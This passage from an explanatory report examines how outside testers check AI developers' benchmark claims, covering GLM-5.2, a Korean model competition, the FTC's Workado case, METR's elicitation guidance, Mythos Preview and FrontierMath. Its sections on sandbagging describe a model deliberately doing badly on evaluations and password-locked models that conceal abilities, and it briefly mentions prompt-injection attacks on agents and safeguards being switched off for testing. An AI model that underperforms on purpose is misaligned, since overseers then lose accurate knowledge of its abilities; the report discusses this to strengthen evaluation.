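Two months later CAISI tested GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from another Chinese company, Z.ai. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists Z.ai's claims beside CAISI's results for each subject.

Z.ai called GLM-5.2 the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks and placed its capability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open model for coding. It disagreed about the comparison with Claude because GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, while Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named, scored 60%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

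The hidden test was hardly needed to show a gap between the models, because one also appeared on the public SWE-bench Verified. In CAISI's harness, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%. CAISI warns that its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits. This setup could explain a difference from Z.ai's own figure, but it less easily explains a 12-point difference between two models that CAISI tested.

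PortBench also gives reason for caution about the progress of American models. CAISI found that scores on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79% for Opus 4.6 to 87% for Opus 4.8, while scores on the hidden PortBench rose only from 60% to 60.7%. Each PortBench score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the test could have missed a real improvement of several points, and the results don't show that Anthropic trained for the public benchmark. But if a lower hidden score raises that suspicion about a Chinese model, it raises the same question about Opus 4.8.

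CAISI tried to test GLM-5.2 fairly. It reproduced Z.ai's scores on GPQA Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition. It ran the compressed version of the model that Z.ai appears to offer customers. For mathematics, it used Z.ai's prompt, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The American models also had an advantage because CAISI turned off their system-level safeguards, which can block requests, to measure the most the models could do. That is sensible for a study of national capabilities, but ordinary customers get the safeguards, so the American lead in hacking may be smaller in practice.

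Z.ai had reported no results for hacking, agent security or safeguards against misuse, and CAISI's findings in these areas were mixed. GLM-5.2 never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing software attacks, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. But CAISI also tried 31 publicly known attacks that hide instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents to take control of an AI agent, and none worked on GLM-5.2. So a developer that omits a figure isn't necessarily hiding a bad result. It may not have run the test, or may not have thought that customers would care.

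### Motif 3 and the South Korean competition

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT runs a competition to develop a national AI model. In the second round, in August 2026, it tested models from four companies and had to eliminate one. 서 (2026) reported in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* that the ministry commissioned Artificial Analysis to test all four. The ministry therefore did not have to rely on the companies to report their own results. Artificial Analysis's index combines nine benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench, into one score.

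The index counted for 25 points out of 100. A Korean-language benchmark from the NIA, a government agency, counted for 15, expert ratings for 35 and user ratings for 25.

| Company | Artificial Analysis index | Total in the competition |
|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 69.0 |
| Motif Technologies | 47 | 65.8 |

Motif 3 led the index by ten points, but the ministry eliminated its developer, Motif, on 18 August. 정 (2026) reported in *독파모 2차전, 벤치마크 1위도 탈락…'사용성'이 승부 갈랐다* that the vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, acknowledged the strong benchmark score but said Motif 3 had rated poorly for usability. Motif filed an objection on 27 August and asked for the detailed scores, which the ministry published that evening.

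*모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이, 2026), a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University, breaks down the scores. Motif came first on the index but last in everything else, with 12.7 of 15 points on the Korean benchmark, 27.1 of 35 from the experts and 14.1 of 25 from users.

Motif complained that the scoring had shrunk its lead. Its 16-point lead over LG on the index became about 4 points in the competition, because each index point counted for roughly a quarter of a competition point. To catch LG overall through the index alone, Motif would have needed an index score of about 60, close to the 61 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored the following month (서, 2026, *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*). If the ministry had given the leader all 25 points and the others a proportionate share, Motif would have gained about 4.5 points on LG, and LG would have been eliminated.

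The conversion rule therefore decided which company left, but that doesn't make it unfair. 이 argues that shrinking the differences was reasonable, because nobody knows exactly what a difference on the index means. The index also tests only English, and the competition was meant to produce a model that Koreans would use. He is more critical of the 35 points that depended on written reviews by ten experts, because he considers the group too small and its reviews hard to reproduce. Seoul Shinmun's *공정성 논란 휩싸인 독파모… 과기정통부, 모티프 이의제기에 세부점수 공개* (2026) reports another dispute, over whether the evaluation was blind. If reviewers knew which company had made each model, reputation might have influenced their ratings.

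The accusation of training for the benchmark arose from the work of AfterQuery, an American data company that finds a model's weak areas on benchmarks and supplies data and training methods to improve them. In July, it offered to raise particular scores for companies in the competition. *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업* (서, 2026) reported that AfterQuery later described itself on LinkedIn as the "sole data partner" for Motif 3. AfterQuery advertised Motif 3's results on four benchmarks, two of which were in the index at the time and one of which had been in it earlier.

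Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, denied that the work was aimed at benchmark scores. He said that AfterQuery sells many kinds of practice tasks for AI agents, that a generally useful model must be able to do such tasks, and that it needs data to learn them. If the model becomes a better agent, its benchmark scores also rise.

Both this defence and the suspicion are plausible, because practice on agent tasks might raise the index score by making a model better at agent work in general or only at the kinds of task on the index. AfterQuery has a commercial reason to exaggerate its part in a high score, and the rival companies had an obvious interest too. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that these companies complained that Motif attacked the evaluation without answering questions about its own model.

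At its briefing on 18 August, the ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting. 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, quotes an unnamed person in the industry who objected that Artificial Analysis receives only the model's output, from which it is hard to establish what data a developer used or how it trained the model.

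The objection is sound, because the critics suspected training on similar tasks, which may leave no trace in the output. The ministry's statement is therefore evidence against the crudest form of cheating but has little bearing on what the critics suspected. The statement is not evidence of guilt either. 이 writes that nobody has confirmed any wrongdoing, although Motif did buy data related to the index.

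Coming first on one measure and last on the others also does not prove that Motif trained for the index. The other measures covered Korean and ease of use, and a model could be good at English agent tasks but weak at both. Rankings can change this much when the tests change, as LG's did. LG had the highest benchmark score of any entrant in the first round, with 33.6 points out of 40, and came last on the index in the second.

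The most useful proposal came from another unnamed industry source, who wanted companies to publish how they use outside training data and what their models scored before and after training on it. If Motif kept earlier versions of its model, it could make this comparison on the index and on unrelated tests.

The government rejected Motif's objection on 10 September. The notice apparently gave no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain its reasoning to Motif separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). The ministry had planned to look mainly for procedural unfairness, so the rejection does not settle how Motif 3 was trained. Motif had already said it would not return for the third round, whatever the result.

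For that round, the ministry plans a "moving target", with criteria that it will adjust with the companies as the technology changes (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*). Artificial Analysis also changes its tests and weights regularly to make them harder to train for. The ministry had weakened that protection by announcing a fixed number of points for the index in advance. A moving target restores it, but companies may suspect favouritism if the criteria change after their models are finished. The ministry could avoid both problems by fixing the rules early and keeping the tasks secret until the test.

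### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection law, so it dealt with advertising rather than model rankings. Workado, a small Arizona company, charged $49 a month for unlimited use of a tool that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a text. It advertised the tool as 98.3% accurate.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the model behind Workado's tool came from students in Norway, who built it for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on summaries of academic papers, half written by researchers and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their tests on academic text, but Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. Workado did not test the tool on such text, and it also told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts and Wikipedia.

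The students had also tested the model on everyday writing and published the results. Its best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI text was 74.5%, and it correctly identified only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

When the FTC announced its case against Workado in April 2025, it contrasted "98 percent" with an accuracy of "just 53 percent" in independent testing. The model's own developers had done that testing, though they were independent of Workado. The 53% also leaves out the human-written texts, so it is not an accuracy rate in the same sense as the 98%. Comparing accuracy with accuracy gives a gap of about 24 points (98.3 − 74.5) instead of 45.

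This affects whether the FTC was fair to say that the product "did no better than a coin toss". If both figures came from the same test and half its texts were by humans, the model must have been right about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53% and 96% is about 74.5%. It would then have wrongly labeled about 4% of human texts as AI-written, while a coin toss would mislabel half. The remark is fair for a customer who only wanted to know whether the detector would catch AI-written copy. Either way, the advertised figure was far too high for everyday writing.

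The legal standard comes from section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the complaint alleged that Workado's claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked adequate support for it at the time. A company can therefore break the law by giving customers a performance figure without proper evidence, even if nobody has measured the true figure.

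Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the order became final in August 2025. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well its products detect AI content unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated the tests or other evidence objectively, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient when considered with all other relevant and reliable evidence, so the company could not rely on one good result and ignore several bad ones.

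The order requires Workado to keep its test data, any results that contradict its claims, and records of how it kept training data out of its tests. It must also keep its reasons for thinking that the test data suited the expected use, something it had neglected. It had to email its subscribers about the settlement and must send the FTC compliance reports. The order lasts 20 years, and FTC staff may pose as customers to check that the company obeys it.

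The FTC's analysis of the draft order also described a requirement to post the supporting evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order refers to this requirement but doesn't contain it. The evidence must therefore exist, but the order doesn't guarantee that customers can read it.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool for independent testing. It declined, replying that the company's evidence could include independent tests and that the order was sufficient without requiring them. (A later section discusses duties to involve outside evaluators.)

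### What each authority could do

| | CAISI | South Korean ministry | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | The models, run on its own servers, and the developers' published claims | Benchmark results, expert ratings and user ratings | Advertisements, Workado's conduct and published tests of the model |
| Require | Nothing from DeepSeek or Z.ai | Compliance with the competition's rules | Evidence for future claims, records, customer notices and reports |
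| Punish | Only by publishing its findings | Elimination from the competition | No fine in the settlement, but up to $53,088 for each later violation |

CAISI had the best tests and the least power over the companies it tested. It showed that V4 Pro did worse on certain tasks than DeepSeek's report suggested, but it could not ask DeepSeek which other benchmarks the company had run or what the model had trained on. One advantage of CAISI's position was that neither Chinese company could delay the tests or veto the results.

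The FTC had the most legal power and, in this case, did not need to run its own tests. The students' published results showed that the 98.3% figure did not apply to everyday writing, and their description of the training data explained why. If the students had published neither, the FTC could still have challenged the lack of evidence, but it would have known much less about how wrong the figure was.

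The same law seems harder to apply to selective benchmark reporting. If a developer says its model scored 90% on GPQA Diamond and an outsider gets the same result, the claim is well supported, even if the developer left out a benchmark on which the model did badly. A broad claim that one model is as capable as another would be easier to challenge, because it implies something about the missing results. The Workado order leaves open whether the law covers selective reporting, because it applies only to Workado's detection products and the company settled before any court considered the case.

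The ministry was in a better position than either American agency to ask about training, because the companies wanted its support. It could admit companies to the third round only if they submitted a record of the outside data they had used in training, with scores from before and after its use. This would take honest entrants little effort and give the ministry information about training that Artificial Analysis could not get from the models' output.

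## What does it mean when the independent score is higher?

The authorities in these cases were checking figures that might make a product look too good. When a test measures a dangerous ability, though, such as hacking or helping someone build a weapon, a developer may prefer a low score, because it may have to delay a release or pay for safeguards if the score is high. On these tests, a negative gap, where the independent score is higher than the developer's figure, is more worrying than a positive one. Customers would be pleased to find that Heron is better at science than its developer reported, but if it is better at hacking, its safeguards may be too weak.

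### What a low score can save

OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024 and gave it a "medium" rating for the risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company believed the model could help experts plan an attack but could not meaningfully help novices. A month later, Luca Righetti pointed out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that this distinction mattered because, under OpenAI's voluntary commitments, a "high" rating would have stopped the company from releasing the model until it had added safeguards, such as training it to refuse dangerous questions more reliably. A "medium" rating required no special precautions.

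OpenAI argued that novices would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. It had not finished developing a laboratory test of this, so it relied on three multiple-choice tests. Righetti reasons that such tests support OpenAI's conclusion only if they are clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails them. On the first, about finding what is wrong with a laboratory procedure, the final o1-preview scored 81%, while experts who could search the internet had scored about 79%. On the second, about practical knowledge that published papers leave out, a near-final version scored 69%, but OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. The model fell clearly short only on the third, about copying and joining pieces of DNA, where it scored 39%, compared with 60% for experts and 20% for guessing.

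The test conditions might explain even that shortfall, since the experts used specialised DNA software and the model had none. But the US AI Safety Institute soon gave o1-preview such software and found that the software helped with another biology task but had no clear effect on this one. Righetti could not tell whether the model deserved a "high" risk rating, and he doubted that OpenAI could.

In an example protocol for testing dangerous abilities, METR ties precautions to the score. The developer measures the model's ability, adds a margin for later improvements, and compares the result with agreed thresholds. A developer whose model crosses a threshold could reasonably pause and write better tests, but METR warns that the developer might then face intense pressure to write tests that give the result it wants.

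### Four explanations for a low figure

Suppose Heron's developer reports 20% on a set of hacking tasks and an outside tester gets 45% with the same version of the model, on enough tasks to rule out chance as the reason for the gap.

The developer may have done too little elicitation. The tester can check this by running the developer's original set-up and then trying better tools that already existed when the developer ran its test. If Heron scores 20% with the original set-up and 45% with the better tools, the developer missed a higher score that it could have found.

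If the better tools appeared only six months later, the 20% may have been a fair measurement at the time, but it's a poor guide to what people can do with Heron now. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's capability figure as a lower bound, which the developer should publish with the test conditions. For models that anyone can download, it calls for elicitation testing before release, because the developer can't control the model afterwards.

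Caution can explain a higher independent score only when the developer's figure is a prediction. Even then, being cautious about a hacking test means predicting a high score, so a developer would struggle to defend a low prediction as caution.

The remaining possibility is deliberate understatement, often called sandbagging. The developer may have run a better test and kept the result to itself, or trained the model to fail. Scores alone can't prove this, because a developer that wants a low score can get one by making little effort. An investigator would need internal results or testimony from staff. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* notes that a model can also do badly on purpose. Its developer might then be as misled as everyone else.

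### METR's three kinds of failure

Under METR's guidelines, evaluators begin with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, give it the best available agent software, and choose the version that scores highest. They then sort the remaining failures by kind, which determines how to treat them:

| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On test tasks |
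|---|---|---|---|
| Easily fixed fault ("spurious") | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it or work around it | Fix it and rerun the task, continue from that point, or count the run as a success |
| Real limit | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt to improve the model or its tools | Leave the failure in the score |
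| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it uses up its budget | Fix at least the most important types, or decide to treat them as easily fixed faults | Leave the failure in the score, unless the evaluators decided to treat it as an easily fixed fault |

Test tasks are treated more strictly to avoid overfitting. Teaching the model a concept because one test task requires it would fit the model to the test, while restoring missing instructions would not, since that would help on almost any task. Refusals count as easily fixed because someone who steals or downloads a model can remove them with a little extra training.

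Deciding which failures are easily fixed takes judgement. As a rule of thumb, METR treats a fault as easily fixed if it keeps recurring and an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it. METR acknowledges that misclassifying failures can make a model look weaker or stronger than it is.

METR tried the classification on GPT-4o in 2024, using 77 programming, research and hacking tasks. It had people identify the most important mistake in each of 152 failed attempts, and classed 78 of the mistakes as easily fixed, 68 as real limits and 6 as trade-offs.

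METR then chose ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to an unsupported conclusion. Researchers went back to that point, had the model try again until it avoided the mistake, and let it continue. Four of the ten runs succeeded. With so few runs, the true success rate could plausibly be between 12% and 74%, and some runs might have succeeded on a second try without any correction. But software could probably make the same correction, since the weaker GPT-4 Turbo recognised this kind of mistake in all 20 cases METR showed it.

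The experiment also shows why an evaluator should rerun repaired tasks where possible. Suppose Heron solves 20 of 100 tasks and half of its 80 failures look easily fixed. Counting all 40 as successes would raise Heron's score to 60%, but if only four in ten of them succeed after repair, as with GPT-4o, the score is 36%.

### Why hidden tasks are not enough

Keeping test tasks secret prevents a developer from inflating a score by training on them, but METR argues that it mostly doesn't prevent a developer from understating what its model can do. Developers usually train a model to be a helpful assistant, which leaves it poorly prepared to work alone for hours with a command line. A developer that wants a low score can leave the model in that state, and it will fail the tasks even if nobody at the company has seen them.

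An outside tester who makes little effort will also get a low score. If Heron's developer reports 20% and a hurried tester gets 21%, the figures agree, but both may be far below what a determined hacker could achieve.

Hidden tasks do help in one case, where a developer takes a model that is naturally good at hacking and trains it to fail the particular tasks in a known test. Ordinary elicitation would not undo this training, because it aims to improve the model's general performance, not its results on particular tasks. But the model would do much better on new tasks than on the old ones, which would reveal the training.

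In other cases, someone has to check that the evaluators made a reasonable effort. METR suggests that outsiders could do all the elicitation themselves or examine the developer's report. Failing that, the developer could state publicly that it tried its best, and staff could speak up if that was untrue. (The next section considers how much access outsiders need for this, with METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports as an example.)

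### Checks on the evaluators' effort

METR wants someone to read every test run that did not get full marks and write down why the model failed. A third party can then check whether the evaluators overlooked easily fixed faults. Failures on easy tasks are a warning sign, and so is a score that falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs.

Reading the records of test runs takes a lot of work. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study in which nine models attempted each of 71 hacking tasks ten times. This produced 6,390 records, many of them over 10,000 words long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 670 hours to read 1,000 records of 10,000 words each. AI models could do much of the first reading, but people would still have to check a sample.

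The evaluators' declaration that they know of no easy way to improve much on their result is useful mainly because it records what they believed. If internal messages later show that they knew of a better set-up, they can't use the excuse that nobody asked them about it. They don't have to rule out every possible trick, since another team that tried 100 ideas might well find one that worked.

Ideally, a second team then tries to raise the score. If a developer's own team works on this for a month without finding much more ability, METR considers that moderately good evidence. The team may still have missed a simple trick, and better agent software may later make the score easy to raise.

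The last check is to compare the model's later performance with the evaluators' projection. Suppose they measure 45% for Heron and project that better tools will raise this to no more than 60% within a year. A result of 58% would support their safety margin, while 80% would show that it was too small. Anthropic made a similar projection for Claude 3, which had passed none of the hardest tests on weapons. Righetti notes that Anthropic gave the model a 30% chance of crossing an early-warning threshold within three months. One outcome can't show whether 30% was right, but a record of many such projections could.

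METR also proposes testing the elicitation procedure on a "password-locked" model, which is trained to show an ability only when given a password. If evaluators get the same score with and without the password, their procedure can uncover that kind of hidden ability.

How much elicitation effort is enough depends on who might misuse the model. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades developers' safety policies partly on whether the developers' elicitation would match that of likely attackers. It gave 75% on this point to a policy that promised to match them, and called for more detail about the resources the policy assumed attackers would have.

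### More effort and higher scores

METR could not set an upper limit on o1-preview's abilities. It received the model on 3 September 2024 and stopped testing on 9 September, three days before OpenAI (2024) published its safety report. With a basic agent program, o1-preview did worse than the best public models. After METR adapted the program, for example by having it choose among several options at each step, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model METR had tested. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models, so the improvement came at least partly from fitting the program to o1-preview.

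METR found that o1-preview did not outperform the best public model, but warned that this result probably understated what the model could do with more computing power or a little extra training. A few days' work had already improved its performance substantially, and only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits.

OpenAI's own hacking scores for o1-preview also understated the released model's ability, but in this case the reason was that OpenAI had tested a near-final version. With 12 attempts at each task, that version solved 26.7% of high-school-level challenges and 2.5% of professional ones. The final version solved 43.0% and 7.3%. OpenAI published both sets of results and judged that the higher scores were still below its threshold for "medium" risk.

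A low score from an outside tester can mislead in the same way. In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, and concluded that language models were unlikely to disrupt hacking in their present state. Its test gave the model a program and demanded an immediate answer, with no written reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, built a system called Naptime that lets a model reason, run code, use a debugger and check its answer. They compared the two approaches on tasks that involve exploiting faults in how a program handles memory. GPT-4 Turbo's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

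| Test | Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

On the first test, most of the gain came from the tools. On the second, the tools hardly helped with a single attempt, and the larger gain came from combining them with repeated attempts. Glazunov and Brand's headline result for the second test was a rise from 0.24 to 0.76, but part of that rise came from a more reliable crash detector and an unintended easy solution. In the table, every score for that test uses that detector and excludes the easy solution.

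The prompt also affected scores. Meta's instructions left out that the buffer-overflow tasks required exploiting a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying this, the score of the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to 0.72. By METR's definition, the omission was an easily fixed fault.

Meta's tests therefore showed what the models could do with one restrictive set-up. But Glazunov and Brand thought models still needed to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work.

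By 2026, some outside testers had better access than METR had to o1-preview. SecureBio, an organisation that studies biological risks, had 18 days between receiving OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several versions of the model, including one without biological safeguards, which let SecureBio test the model's biological knowledge without refusals affecting the results. SecureBio found no distinct jump in biological ability over earlier models. It also found that an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused requests about evading DNA order screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused them all.

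### When danger is good publicity

Developers sometimes choose the higher rating. In July 2025, OpenAI said it was treating ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further tests had led it to rate a model "Critical" for hacking for the first time. That rating required stronger safeguards.

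Such announcements have drawbacks for a developer, but they also advertise a powerful model. Sceptics made this point about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic considered the model so good at hacking that it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden", because it made strong claims about a model that outsiders couldn't evaluate.

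The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to test Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier models, with a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology news site DIGIT that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and separated the skill of exploiting a known software flaw from that of finding one. To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

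Epoch collected published scores, some of them from Anthropic, so its index is not fully independent. But AISI's simulations also contributed to the jump. In one of them, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. Epoch also found two reasons why some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Several testers had used an early version that was about as good as GPT-5.5, and some benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

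The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models. If organisations searched three times as hard, they might have found three times as many flaws with an older model. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

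Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily audited code library, and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. Curl is a hard test for any new tool because its maintainers had already fixed the flaws that earlier tools could find. Epoch concluded that the model's practical advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

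Others read the evidence differently. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, describes significant advances in both finding and exploiting flaws. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" after critics called his video about the model too alarmist.

Testers could settle much of this by giving Mythos Preview and an older model the same code, tools and budget, and counting the real flaws and false alarms from each. They would need Anthropic's permission. They would also have to work as hard to get good results from the older model as from the new one, or Mythos Preview's advance would look larger than it was.

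## Which arrangements between developer and evaluator deserve trust?

Most outside tests depend on the developer for something. A fair comparison of Mythos Preview with an older model, for example, would need Anthropic's permission. Before relying on an independent score, readers should find out who wrote the tasks, held the answers, ran the model, paid for the work and decided what to publish.

| Arrangement | Writes the tasks | Holds the answers | Runs the model | Pays | Decides what to publish |
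|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-testing | Developer, or the makers of a public benchmark | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer testing with outside review | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer for the tests, often donors for the review | Reviewer, within limits agreed with the developer |
| Commissioned testing | Outside tester | Tester, sometimes the developer too | Tester or developer | Developer | Depends on the contract |
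| Testing through a public service | Outside tester | Outside tester | Developer's servers, at the tester's request | Tester | Tester |
| Government testing | Government or outside groups | Government | Government, on its own servers or through a cloud service | Taxpayers | Government |

The column showing who held the answers matters most to a reader who suspects that Heron memorised them, while the column showing who could stop publication matters most to one who suspects selective reporting. Even a tester with no obligations to the developer can publish a contaminated score if the benchmark has been on the internet for years.

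A developer has little say over what testers publish if they use the public service as ordinary customers. But these testers can't test unreleased versions, and often can't read the model's full reasoning. Government testing isn't funded by the developer, but it can still involve conflicts of interest, as CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models showed.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and then announced a record score on it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, and has the statements and solutions for all but 50 of them. Epoch may test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else, including other laboratories that want to check the answer key.

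Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only in time for OpenAI's announcement of o3 on 20 December. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Epoch disclosed the involvement in the fifth update to its paper, in a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. Epoch explained only later who owned the problems and who had the solutions.

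More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and many did not know who was paying. Epoch could have told them that the sponsor was an AI company, because its contract allowed this. Epoch has since promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part.

OpenAI agreed not to train its models on the problems, but the agreement was verbal, so outsiders don't know exactly what it covers. As The Decoder describes it, the agreement concerns training, which would leave OpenAI free to use the problems as a development set.

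Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement or used the problems in this way. Epoch's Elliot Glazer wrote that he believed OpenAI's reported score was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems held back from OpenAI. Epoch's later test of o3 roughly matched the lower of OpenAI's two scores, but this doesn't rule out misuse, since access to the solutions could have raised Epoch's result as well as OpenAI's.

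### What the held-back problems can show

The held-back set has 50 problems, and OpenAI receives the statements but not the solutions. Epoch was still preparing the set when OpenAI announced o3's score, so it could not be used to check the score at the time.

The set is a good way to check whether a model has learned Epoch's solutions. If OpenAI's next model solves 40% of the other 250 problems but only 10% of those in the set, and the two groups are equally hard, access to the solutions is the likely explanation. Smaller effects are harder to detect. For a model that solves about 25% of the problems, the difference between its scores on the two groups has a standard error of 6.7 points, so access to the solutions would have to inflate the score by about 13 points before the comparison clearly showed it.

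Using only the problem statements, OpenAI could also work out its own solutions to the 50 held-back problems, by hiring mathematicians or by running a model many times and keeping the most common answer. It could also use the statements to write practice problems in the same areas of mathematics. Both methods would help on the held-back problems as well as the rest, so the two scores might still agree.

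The arrangement may also be unfair to other developers, because OpenAI can study 250 problems with full solutions and its competitors can't. Comparing companies on the held-back set removes the advantage of having the solutions, but OpenAI still knows the questions. The set also can't show whether OpenAI's money influenced which kinds of problem went into the benchmark. Epoch's freedom to publish unfavourable results is the better safeguard against that influence, and Epoch used it when it published a score for o3 far below OpenAI's headline score.

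### How hidden tasks leak

When an outside tester runs Heron through its developer's public service, the developer's computers must receive the full text of every question to produce an answer. The service may keep a copy, and the developer may later add it to training data or an engineer may read it while looking for faults. The tester keeps the answer key, but the developer has the questions and its own model's attempts at them.

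Questions leak less easily from school examinations than from AI benchmarks. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, compare AI benchmarks with the SAT, the American university entrance test. The SAT's publisher keeps its questions confidential, and candidates remember only a little of the test after they leave the room, whereas a server that receives a benchmark's questions can record all of them.

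Many providers let customers turn off the storage of their requests. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, point out that testers must still trust the provider not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the questions not to make a mistake. They suggest treating a test as leaked once anyone puts it online or sends it to a model over the internet. This is stricter than necessary for a one-off test, since the model can't have trained on questions that its developer is receiving for the first time, but it is sensible when testing the next version of the model. A series of scores on the same hidden questions therefore becomes a less trustworthy measure of progress as it goes on.

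Questions can leak even if they never pass through a developer's server. In a Kaggle competition on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described and graphed the hidden test data, and they used it to improve their entries.

The surest protection is to run the model on computers that the tester controls, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's models. Kaggle does this in some competitions by running entrants' programs on machines with no network connection. But a company that keeps its model secret would have to trust the tester with a copy, which may be worth billions of dollars.

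A tester can also use tasks that did not exist when the developer finished the model. The Konwinski Prize, a version of SWE-bench run as a competition, freezes the entries for three months and then tests them on software problems that people reported in the meantime. The organisers of a competition on predicting what proteins do waited for laboratories to publish the answers after the deadline. These tests are hard to cheat on, but the results take months to arrive, and few subjects have such a ready supply of new tasks.

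Some benchmarks publish half their questions and hide the rest. A model that does much better on the public half has probably trained on it. If both halves have leaked, though, the scores may be similar, and comparing them won't reveal the leak.

Sculley and colleagues work or have worked at Kaggle, so they have an interest in recommending competitions. Google owns Kaggle and also competes in the tests such a platform might run. These interests don't weaken the technical argument for testing models offline, but other developers might want a different company to hold their models.

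### Hidden questions, public rules

Keeping test questions secret creates its own trust problem, because outsiders can't check the answer key or tell whether the test favours a paying client. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken* proposes hiding a benchmark's questions, answers and exact marking rules, while publishing what it is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so.

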